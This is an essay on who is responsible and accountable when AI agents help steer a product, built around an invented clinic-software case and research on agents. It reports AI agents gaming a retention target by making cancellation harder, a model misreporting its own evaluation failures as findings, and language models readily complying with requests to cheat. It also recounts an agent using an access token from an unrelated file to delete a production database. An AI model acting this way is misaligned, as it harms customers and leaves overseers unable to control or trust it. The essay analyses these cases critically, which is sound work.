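# Responsibility and accountability when AI agents help set a product's direction

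## What responsibility, accountability and liability mean when agents help steer a product

Software companies have long had some people decide what to build and others build it. AI agents now do much of the building, and some companies also let them help decide what to build. These agents read customer data, propose and rank features, and release the results. When such a release harms someone, it is hard to say who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean that someone did the work, deserves blame for it, has to explain it to somebody, or owes money because of it, and these often apply to different people.

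### Agents and the decisions they make

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. A coding agent is one example, but a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) describes how a coding agent's work usually proceeds. The agent receives a task, writes the code, saves it under its own name and opens a pull request, which is a formal proposal to merge the change into the product. A developer then reads, approves and merges the proposal.

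Product direction means the choices about what a product is for, what gets built next, for whom, and at what risk. Companies seldom make all of these choices in one place. Many are made in the backlog, the ordered list of work a team intends to do, so whoever orders it sets part of the direction, whether or not anyone calls it strategy. An agent that picks the top item has much more influence on the product than one that only writes the code for it.

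A bounded decision is a choice the agent may make alone within set limits of scope, money, access or reversibility. Farrag and Saber found an example when they read the documentation of four coding tools. One vendor describes an agent that approves code changes by itself as long as the risk stays below a threshold that a person configured once.

Companies vary widely in how much they let agents do on their own. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* recounts how Michael McCullough, president of the consultancy Improving, described the range to a meeting of technology leaders. Companies start by experimenting, then give agents single tasks under close supervision, then run them across departments while people monitor the work instead of approving each step. At the far end of the range, agents start and finish work by themselves within guardrails. McCullough thought most companies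 were nowhere near that stage, and because he builds agents for a living, he has little reason to understate their progress.

Agents' abilities are less and less the limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's coverage of the update and reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is the more reliable number. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a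 systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time hardly changed.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic sells coding agents and presumably uses them more than most firms do, so a company that makes clinic software should expect agents to write a smaller share of its code.

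Neither figure measures how well models make decisions. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. This is probably because reinforcement learning, the training method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best where a program can check success. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Choosing a product's direction looks similar. But an agent that does a week's work by itself will settle many small questions about the product along the way, so a company can't easily use its ability to do long tasks without also relying on its judgement.

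### The clinic example

I will use an invented example from here on. Two founders run a small company that sells appointment-scheduling software to medical clinics, which pay by the month. Their only employee is a developer. They rent an agent tool from one company, and the tool runs on a model from another. One Monday the founders tell their agents to "raise retention by 5%". Retention is the share of customers who keep paying from one period to the next. The agents may reorder the backlog, write code and release changes without asking, as long as they spend no more than $500. The developer checks the changes for faults.

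The agents find in the usage records that most departing clinics cancel with a button on the settings page. The backlog also includes a fix for double-booked appointments, which would probably keep some clinics too, but more slowly and less surely. The agents put the cancellation page at the top of the backlog. Within a day they release a version in which a clinic must click through four screens, turn down a discount and then answer a confirmation e-mail. The work costs about $40. Nothing breaks, the employee approves it, and retention goes up. Some weeks later, the manager of a clinic that has closed discovers two months of charges because she never got past the third screen. She wants to know who is responsible.

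The founders chose a goal and a $500 limit, but nobody at the company explicitly chose to make cancelling harder. Every step the agents took was within the limit, because it caps only what they can cost the company and not what they can cost a clinic.

### Four answers to the manager's question

| Sense | Meaning | Who it points to in the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Task responsibility | Being the one who does a piece of work | The agents, for ranking, writing and releasing the change; the employee, for looking it over |
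| Moral responsibility | Being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome | Open to dispute; perhaps the founders, for a careless instruction |
| Accountability | The duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences | The employee towards the founders; the founders towards whoever can make them answer |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty | Most obviously the company, which has the contract with the clinic |

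An agent can have task responsibility, but on most views it can't have any of the other kinds. Much of the difficulty comes from people seeing that an agent has task responsibility and talking as if it had the others too.

The other three can also occur separately when only people are involved. A shop may be liable to refund a faulty kettle without being to blame, because it had no means of knowing about the fault. The founders could be to blame for reading the manager's complaint and doing nothing, yet not be liable because they were within their contract. The employee might have to account for approving the change and turn out to have done what the job required. Moral responsibility is the most demanding of the three, because most theories require some control over the outcome and some knowledge of it, and in the clinic case there was little of either.

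Technology companies tend to use the word "ownership" for responsibility, accountability and liability alike, which hides the differences between them. Schuurman (2026), in *You Can't Delegate Accountability to an Agent*, defines accountability as belonging to whoever "owns the outcome", and holds that this must always be a named person. In *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, the agent "owns" the workflow because it carries out the work from end to end. Two people can therefore agree that "the agent owns retention" when one means that it does the work and the other has stopped expecting to answer for it. Ownership can also mean property, and founders own the company in that sense whatever they delegate. "Owner" also suggests authority, the recognised power to make, refuse or stop a decision, which the person called the owner may not have. *When an agent owns the work* describes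 chief information officers who answer for agents working across departments that they do not run.

### Accountability needs someone to answer to

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens needed a definition narrow enough to test whether the European Union suffered from accountability deficits. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. In an earlier chapter, Bovens allows the actor to be an individual or an agency, and the forum to be a person, an agency, or something as intangible as God or one's conscience. A founder's conscience would be of little use to the clinic manager as a forum, since she can't question it.

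This definition is stricter than everyday usage. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, which lets a forum hold an actor to account. A founder who posts "we take full accountability" after the billing complaint may well have the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if someone can demand an explanation and act if it is inadequate.

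The same test applies to agents. An agent asked why it changed the cancellation page will explain, often fluently, and will take follow-up questions. Schuurman's claim that an agent cannot defend a judgement call in front of a customer or an auditor therefore seems too strong if it means that the agent has no answer to give. The better reason an agent can't be held accountable is that it can't face consequences, which is the last element of Bovens's definition. It has no money, job or reputation to lose, and if the founders switch it off, they are the ones who have to do without it.

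Consequences also depend on which forum is asking for an account. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes explicit that they can be positive as well as negative. If the founders have investors, those investors are a forum, and they will see that retention rose and may reward it. The clinic manager will judge the same release as a trap. She is also the weaker forum, because she can complain and ask for a refund but, unlike a court, cannot compel a reply. The law usually sets out forums for public bodies, while a two-founder company has whatever forums its contracts, its investors and the general law happen to provide.

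Project managers separate responsibility from accountability with a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and people along the top. The letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible people do the work, and there can be several of them. The accountable person signs the work off and answers for it, and by convention each task has exactly one. Schuurman makes the same distinction without the chart. He says an agent can be responsible for work such as drafting a backlog item or writing release notes, but a named human must always be accountable for it.

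If the founders had drawn up a RACI chart, they would have listed the agents as responsible (R) for the cancellation page and had to choose one founder as accountable (A), since each task can have only one A. That is useful when each founder may assume the other is accountable. But the chart has no column for the forum, meaning whoever the accountable founder must answer to. Naming someone as accountable also doesn't give them the time or understanding to decide.

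Schuurman goes a little further, suggesting that for anything an agent produces, a team should ask whether a named person can explain it, defend the choice to someone who disagrees, and redo the work without the agent. In the clinic case, the employee could probably redo the page and, with the logs, explain it, but it is hard to imagine either founder defending it to the clinic manager. Schuurman expects accountability to concentrate on fewer people as agents do more of the work. That may happen where a company assigns accountability deliberately. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* describes the alternative, in which the owner becomes harder to identify and someone ends up answering for the work by default.

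### Who might answer to the clinic

The model provider, the company that trained the model, is the party furthest from the clinic. It knows a lot about how the model tends to behave but nothing about this cancellation page. The tool provider is one step closer. It built the software that turns the model into an agent, including any settings for limits and approvals, and could perhaps have made a money limit harder to mistake for a full set of limits. Both count as providers here. The founders' company is the operator, which puts the agent to work. The European Union's AI Act calls roughly the same party the "deployer".

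The employee was the last person who could have stopped the release and the only one whose approval was recorded, so they are easy to identify afterwards. But their job was to look for faults, and the page worked as the agents had designed it.

The clinic paid the company and has its contract with the company, so a claim for the two months of charges would normally go to the company first. A company can pay and apologise, but it acts only through people and agents, and a refund would not settle which person should have acted differently.

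The two founders set the goal, chose the limit, decided that changes under $500 needed no founder's approval, and stood to gain if retention rose. Their best defence is that they asked for higher retention and the agents chose how to achieve it. The strength of that defence depends on how far the founders' instruction had already determined the agents' choice.

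## How an agent's reading of a goal becomes a product decision

The founders' instruction settled very little. "Raise retention by 5%" specified the direction and size of the change, and the $500 limit ruled out expensive methods, but neither mentioned cancelling or anything else a clinic would notice. The agents did most of the work of turning the instruction into a page with four screens.

### From the instruction to the release

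| Step | What the people supplied | What the agents filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Raise retention by 5%" and a $500 limit | The period, the starting figure, and what must not get worse |
| Interpretation | Nothing | That the trouble lay in how clinics leave |
| Measure | The word "retention" | A count of clinics that are still paying |
| Ranking | Permission to reorder the backlog | How much speed and certainty should count |
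| Defaults | Nothing | That a half-finished cancellation leaves the subscription running |
| Release | Standing permission, and the employee's check for faults | The date, and the choice to change the page for every clinic at once |

The goal of raising retention by 5% specifies neither the period to measure nor whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. Suppose the company has 200 clinics and loses eight a month, so monthly retention is 96%. Raising that by 5% would give an impossible 100.8%, so the agents have to pick a longer period. Over a year, 96% a month compounds to about 61%, which makes the target 64% if the increase is relative or 66% if it is in percentage points. Both mean keeping roughly one more clinic a month, and the founders would probably have accepted either. How soon the agents check their progress matters more. After a month, a change to the cancellation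 page will show up in the results but the fix for double-booked appointments probably won't, so choosing to check then partly decides how the agents will rank the two.

The agents also needed a theory of why clinics left. The usage records showed that clinics cancelled on the settings page but not why, so the agents treated the cancel button as the problem. Someone who phoned three of the clinics that had left might have heard about the double bookings.

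Their measure then makes the mistake hard to see, because the agents count a clinic as retained if it is still paying. The manager who never got past the third screen kept paying for two months after her clinic closed, and she counted as a success the whole time. The target is only about one extra clinic a month, so a few customers like her would be enough to meet it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Human managers with targets have the same problem.

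To rank the options, the agents had to weigh them against each other. The cancellation page would take little to build and was almost certain to improve the metric. The founders never said how much that improvement should count against, say, a clinic's goodwill, and an agent that leaves goodwill out of its ranking in effect gives it a weight of zero.

Defaults are the least visible step, and in this case one caused the harm. Anyone who builds a cancellation form has to decide what happens when a customer stops halfway. The company could pause the billing, send a reminder, or keep charging. The agents may have considered this and chosen to keep charging, or they may have just left the old billing code alone, which has the same effect. If billing had stopped at the first click, the four screens would have annoyed the manager but cost her nothing. Nobody lists defaults in a backlog, so a founder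 who read the whole backlog that Monday would still have missed this one.

The founders had given permission in advance, so the release needed no new decision. The agents could have tested the page on a tenth of the clinics first, but those twenty clinics produce about one departure a month, too few to learn from quickly. An agent working to get fast results therefore has a defensible reason to change the page for every clinic.

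### Three readings of "raise retention"

An agent might take the goal to mean improving onboarding, the help new customers get in setting up the software. On this reading, clinics leave because they never got the software working properly, so the agent writes guides and offers to import each clinic's old calendar. An import could lose appointments, which would be serious for a clinic, but the main risk is that the company waits several months and then finds that onboarding wasn't the problem.

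Discounts work faster, and the main risk is to the company's income. Suppose each clinic pays $100 a month and the agents offer 20% off to 40 clinics that look likely to leave. If 39 of them would have stayed anyway, the company gives up $780 a month to keep one clinic that pays $80. Retention rises, but the company earns less. The $500 limit may not prevent this, because a discount reduces income rather than adding to spending, and the agents have to decide for themselves whether the limit covers it.

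Making cancellation harder costs the company almost nothing at first. Clinics lose time and face unwanted charges, and the company finds out later through complaints, refunds and possibly legal claims. Until then, this reading produces the best figures of the three, so a founder who watches only retention will think it is the best option when it is the worst.

A human product manager would also have had to fill all this in, and some have built cancellation pages just as bad. But a manager who had sat in meetings with the founders would have learned much that the instruction left out, such as whether they would be embarrassed to show the page to a customer. She would also have needed longer than a day, which would have given someone time to ask what she was working on.

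### Degrees of influence

An agent can shape a product without deciding anything. If it only informs, it tells the founders that most departing clinics use the button on the settings page, and the founders work out the remedies. The agent has still chosen which fact to show them. If it recommends, it ranks the options and a founder picks one. If it decides within limits, it makes what the previous section called bounded decisions, as the agents did when they released a $40 change.

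The agent has the most influence when it turns the goal it was given into a smaller sub-goal of its own. For example, "raise retention" might become "reduce completed cancellations". The agent then looks for ways to serve the sub-goal. It might move the cancellation instructions deeper into the help pages, or put e-mails from clinics that want to leave at the bottom of the support queue. Each change would cost less than $500 and look reasonable to an agent with that sub-goal. A founder who reviewed the changes one by one could object to any of them and still not notice that they all served the same sub-goal.

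Many companies expect to give AI more of this influence. In a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, 10% reported handing decision-making powers to AI, and 35% expected to do so within three years. Both figures depend on where respondents draw the line between recommending and deciding.

An agent's recommendation can become the decision without anyone changing the agent's permissions. Suppose agents may only recommend work, and a founder has to approve it. From a backlog of forty items, the agents put three at the top with their reasons. The founder reads those three and approves the first, a cancellation page. She formally made the decision, but the agents' ranking had already excluded the other 37 items. By the following Monday the page is live and other work builds on it. The agents rank the remaining items with that as the starting point, and a fix for double-booking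 slips further down the list. If the founder approves the top item every week for two months, the product will be the same as if her approval had not been required.

Her approvals might all have been right. A founder who has good grounds to trust a ranking doesn't need to redo it. But when new information arrives, such as the first complaint from a clinic, it is a problem if nobody goes back to the 37 items or asks whether the page was a good idea.

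Recent evidence gives little reason to expect the agents to reopen the question themselves. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested for the November round met that standard. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with those tendencies will probably keep the cancellation page if it proposed, built and reviewed the page itself.

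*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their text budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The clinic agents could easily make the same sort of error. They might see cancellations fall after the release and report that clinics are happier to stay.

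These were research and design tasks, and models might do better or worse at product management. But Hong and colleagues found that models were stronger on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and weaker on tasks that needed judgement. If that carries over, the clinic agents will be better at building the cancellation page than at deciding whether to build it. The range of work that models do well is also growing. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the tests because a model could now usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

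### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that works on AI safety, opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna and a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave Luna $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access. Luna's one instruction was to open a shop there and run it at a profit. Andon Labs described this more loosely in its own post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, saying Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it".

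Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. It also picked the stock of books, candles, prints and games. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI among Luna's choices. The instruction to make a profit didn't call for candles or word games, so practically the whole product direction came from the agent.

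People remained responsible for the commitments that someone might need to enforce. Andon Labs signed the lease, so a landlord owed rent would have to pursue the company rather than the agent. The company also employs every worker in the shop, on guaranteed pay, because it doesn't want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, nevertheless describes the arrangement as having zero human "decision-makers". The Andon Market website lists the agent as "Luna, Owner".

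In August the shop made news for a firing attributed to Luna, which had only recommended it. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It had given warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action for months. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and Stan recounts that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. So Luna decided what to sell but only recommended whom to dismiss, and only after a person had raised the question in a way that suggested the answer.

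Mona's instructions were almost as short. It was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). With a budget of $21,000, it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack.

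Mona handled the café's daily operations badly. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

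The tomato order is a better guide to what happened to the clinic, because Mona was solving a real problem. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones, which spoil more slowly, for the fresh sandwiches. It had replaced the goal of good sandwiches with the smaller goal of less spoilage, which it met in a way that was no use to the café. The baristas saw this at once and eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which they called the "Hall of Shame". Nobody was in a position to spot the clinic agents' mistake like this, because their employee was looking for faults in the code and the clinics couldn't see what the agents were trying to do.

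Neither business has met the goal it started with. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-August the shop had not made one. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café took in just over $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left by early May. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of them the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

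Two businesses run by one company are limited evidence, and the company benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. Some of the failures should also become less common as models improve. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the café's repeated orders to Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has a record of it. Better memory would fix that, but Luna would still lack a description of the kind of shop Andon Labs wanted, because the company never gave one.

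### When people set a goal instead of rules

The clinic founders' vagueness looks like an oversight, but vagueness can also be convenient, because a person who leaves the method open never has to say what it will be. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number, and earned the reported number in cents. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents in total, and ten sixes would have earned 60.

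The first study had 597 participants in the United States. One group reported the rolls themselves, and 95% were honest. The others handed the reporting to a simple program, and the experimenters varied how they could instruct it. People who had to write a rule for every number, such as what to report when the die showed a two, were honest about 75% of the time. Another group chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about 50% chose the honest set. The last group set a goal on a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose accuracy. A second study, with 801 people, made delegating optional, and about half chose to delegate. For each way of instructing the program, they were about as honest as the delegators in the first study.

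The dial may make the drop look somewhat larger than it is. Only the notch at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who moved the dial one step towards profit counted as a partial cheat, while a rule-writer had to enter a false number to count as one. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported die rolls instead of these categories, so the effect is probably real, though 15% is a strict measure of honesty.

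The finding is harder to apply to the clinic founders. In the game, nobody could earn more than 35 cents without lying, so "maximize profit" could only be carried out dishonestly. There are honest ways to "raise retention", and the founders may well have had onboarding in mind. They also typed their instruction instead of turning a dial. When 390 people in a third study wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% said they had asked for any cheating, which is close to the figure for the rule-writers and far from the figure for the dial. They also asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. A vague goal is therefore weak evidence that the person who set it wanted something dishonest. The experiments do suggest that people ask for dishonesty more readily when they don't have to spell it out, and a dashboard slider marked "growth" would be more like the dial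 than the founders' typed instruction was.

The agents' behavior in the experiments is more relevant to the clinic. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied about 95% of the time in the die game and about 60% of the time in a second game, where cheating meant under-reporting income to pay less tax to the Red Cross. These models are several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But if some difference persists, a company that gives the cancellation page to AI agents loses a developer who might have refused to build it.

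Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. In the die game, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instruction, worked on all four. The founders could have similarly told their agents never to make cancelling harder, but they would have had to anticipate the problem.

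## Is anyone morally responsible for a choice the agent made?

The founders did not anticipate the cancellation page. Whether that excuses them depends on what moral responsibility requires. Most accounts since Aristotle require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing. If a gust of wind throws someone against a vase, they lack control. A nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug has control but lacks knowledge, provided she had no reason to doubt the label.

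Neither condition, control or knowledge, is absolute. A dog's owner can't determine everything the dog does but can shut the gate, which is usually enough control. A nurse who never reads labels can't use ignorance as an excuse, because she should have known what they said.

The founders had the most control on Monday, when they knew the least about what the agents would do. They could have written a different goal, asked to see a plan first or kept the agents away from billing. Once the page existed, anyone who opened it could have seen the problem, but the founders had already arranged things so that they wouldn't be asked. After reading the clinic manager's complaint, they know about the problem and can take the page down, so if they leave it up, they are plainly responsible for its effects from then on.

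The hard question is how precisely they had to foresee the harm. They could have predicted that agents with a retention target might meet it in a way customers would resent, even if they could hardly have predicted four screens, a discount offer and a confirmation e-mail. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a similar real case from April 2026, in which Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine task. The agent encountered a mismatch in its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The company lost its production database and the backups. Few people would have foreseen that sequence, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent might misuse a powerful credential it can access.

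### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some machines nobody meets the two conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With ordinary machines someone always can. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
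3. Some machines learn while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they will do.
4. Nobody else has the control that those two lack.
5. So when such a machine does harm, nobody is responsible, and society must either give up the machines or accept the gap.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack "complete control" of them. But complete control is too strict a requirement for the first premise. Nobody has complete control of an employee either, and managers still sometimes deserve blame for what their staff do. The premise is plausible if it requires only the kind of control a dog owner has, but in that case the founders had some control of that kind.

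The second premise fits the clinic case poorly because the agents didn't malfunction. They pursued the goal they were given and stayed under $500, so under the old rule the operator, the founders' company, would be responsible. Matthias could rightly reply that "as specified" means little when the specification left nearly everything open, but the founders wrote that specification.

Matthias's machines were unpredictable because they kept learning, but the model behind the clinic agents probably didn't change between Monday and the release. The agents' behavior was hard to predict mainly because "raise retention by 5%" allows so many methods. The founders could have removed much of that uncertainty by adding two sentences to the instruction or asking the agents what they intended to do, so unpredictability is a weaker excuse here than in the third premise. As for the fourth premise, the employee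 could have stopped the release and the tool provider could have built better limits, though neither was asked to judge whether the page was fair.

So the argument supports a narrower conclusion here than it does in general. Perhaps nobody is to blame for this exact page, but somebody may still be to blame for setting the agents to pursue a target without saying what they mustn't do to reach it.

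Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and considers three candidates. If the programmers warned that the weapon might attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices can be attributed to the programmers. The commanding officer ordered its use, but if the weapon selects its own targets, it seems unfair to blame the officer for which ones it selects. The weapon can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons.

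The founders are in the officer's position, except that their company benefits from the harm. Its retention figure rises because the manager is stuck on the third screen, whereas an officer's mission gains nothing when a weapon hits the wrong people. This difference counts against the founders, because people who set a target should find it easier to foresee harms that help to meet it than harms that come from a fault.

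Sparrow's opening principle is also harder to accept outside war. We may well owe it to the people killed that someone is held responsible for their deaths, but it is less clear that someone must be held responsible for two months of subscription charges if the clinic gets its money back. Even if there is a responsibility gap in the clinic case, it doesn't follow that the founders should stop using agents.

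### Tracing the harm back to the decision to delegate

A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he had control when he started drinking. Philosophers call this tracing, and it suggests an obvious reply to Matthias, which is that the founders had control when they decided to delegate. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) defends a sweeping version of this reply. It compares today's systems with Talos, the Golem and early mechanical automata, finds delegated authority and some means of override in all of them, and places responsibility "unambiguously" in human actors and institutions. The comparison is good evidence that people have long worried about this, but it can't show that a particular founder knew enough to deserve blame.

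Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues from organisations, where delegation redistributes responsibility but doesn't remove it. But organisations can redistribute it because the delegate is a person who can take some. If the founders had given the same instruction to a human product manager and she had built the same page, she would carry much of the blame. An agent carries none, so either her share disappears or it goes back to the founders, who would then be more to blame for the same instruction and the same page.

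I think a defender of tracing should accept that, even though it sounds unfair. The founders chose a delegate that couldn't share the blame and, if the experiments by Köbis and colleagues apply here, was less likely than a person to refuse a dishonest job, so it is reasonable to expect more care from them.

The more serious objection is that tracing only justifies blame if the earlier choice was itself culpable. Everybody knows that drinking makes driving dangerous, but giving work to an AI agent is ordinary and often sensible. If the founders' decision to delegate was reasonable, tracing the harm back to it gives no grounds for blaming them. Tracing therefore needs an account of when delegation is reasonable. Mateescu offers five conditions: the user authorises the delegation, its scope is limited, the user can follow what is done, the user can contest it, and the user keeps the skills needed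 to supervise. The founders did worst on scope, since they set a limit on money but none on the categories of decision or domains of work that Mateescu also mentions. However, all five conditions protect the person who delegates, so a company could satisfy them all and still treat its customers badly.

### Negligence in setting the goal

The way the founders set the goal is a better candidate for the culpable act. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, even if nobody intended or noticed the risk. The founders could easily have added a sentence about not trapping customers, or required their approval for anything that affects billing. The risk was also familiar enough to have a name, Goodhart's law. On this view, the founders needed to foresee only that some methods of raising retention are bad for customers, not the four screens in particular.

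Some philosophers, such as Michael Zimmerman, doubt that anyone can be blameworthy for a risk they never thought of. They hold that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier choice the person knew to be wrong, such as skipping a safety course out of laziness. The founders may have made no such choice. They were busy, they typed six words, and neither of them realized that someone might be hurt and went ahead anyway. If Zimmerman is right, very little everyday carelessness is blameworthy, which most people will take as a reason to doubt the theory. But it does explain why a careless founder seems less bad than one who explicitly asked for the cancellation page.

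It is also unclear what a reasonable founder would do, because people have had little time to learn how to word goals for agents that can redesign a product in a day. Drivers, by comparison, have had a century to work out what careful driving looks like. The standard will probably rise as stories like Crane's spread, so an instruction that would be considered unlucky now may be considered negligent in a few years.

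Negligence can't cover every case. Suppose the founders had written "never make it harder to leave", reviewed the plan, and tested the release on a few clinics, but the agents had then raised retention in some other harmful way that no sensible person would have thought of. The founders would have taken reasonable care, and the clinic would still be worse off. If responsibility gaps exist, they are cases like this one, and they are probably much rarer than cases of carelessness.

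Luck can also affect what founders owe other people. If two companies give their agents the same six-word instruction, one company's agents might write onboarding guides while the other's build the cancellation page. Both pairs of founders were equally careless, so it is hard to see how one pair could be more blameworthy. Yet only the second pair has a clinic manager on the phone, and they owe her something because of what their agents did.

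### The company as a responsible agent

The manager might say that she doesn't care which founder was careless, because *the company* did this to her. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a claim like "the company did this" can be literally true. On their view, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about the options, and has control over which one it chooses. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions.

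They argue that a group can also reach judgements that most of its members reject. Suppose the two founders and their employee had voted on the page, and had a rule to release any change that will work and is fair to clinics.

| | Will it raise retention? | Is it fair to clinics? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second founder | Yes | No | No |
| Employee | No | Yes | No |
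| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each of the two reasons and follows its rule, it releases the page, although two of its three people oppose the release. This is a "discursive dilemma". The second founder can say she thought the page was unfair, and the employee can say they thought it wouldn't work, so blaming each person separately leaves something out. List and Pettit argue that the company made the decision and can be to blame for it.

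No such vote took place, and the agents did the judging. A defender of group agency could say that the agents have become part of how the company decides, much as a voting rule is, so their ranking was the company's judgement. This would let the manager blame the company without finding a guilty founder. But the company may not meet the second of List and Pettit's conditions. It had evidence about what clinics wanted, but nothing in its procedure weighed that evidence morally unless the agents did.

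The more practical worry is that a company of three people is little more than those people. If the company is blamed, the founders may feel that they aren't to blame themselves. But List and Pettit think members can be responsible alongside the group, for instance for how they designed it. The clinic founders designed a company in which nobody had to ask whether a change was fair.

Better voting rules won't solve the problem either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about procedures like the one in the table. Any such procedure that always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and never fragments responsibility among several parties, must be a dictatorship, in which one party determines the result. A company can create a dictatorship by letting one founder decide. Letting an agent decide would have the same formal structure, but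 the agent could not bear the responsibility that the structure is supposed to concentrate.

### Owing an answer without being to blame

Someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by honest mistake isn't to blame, but they should still return it and explain. The founders have similar obligations, whether or not they were negligent. The company should return the two months of payments it has from the closed clinic, and the manager is entitled to know how it happened.

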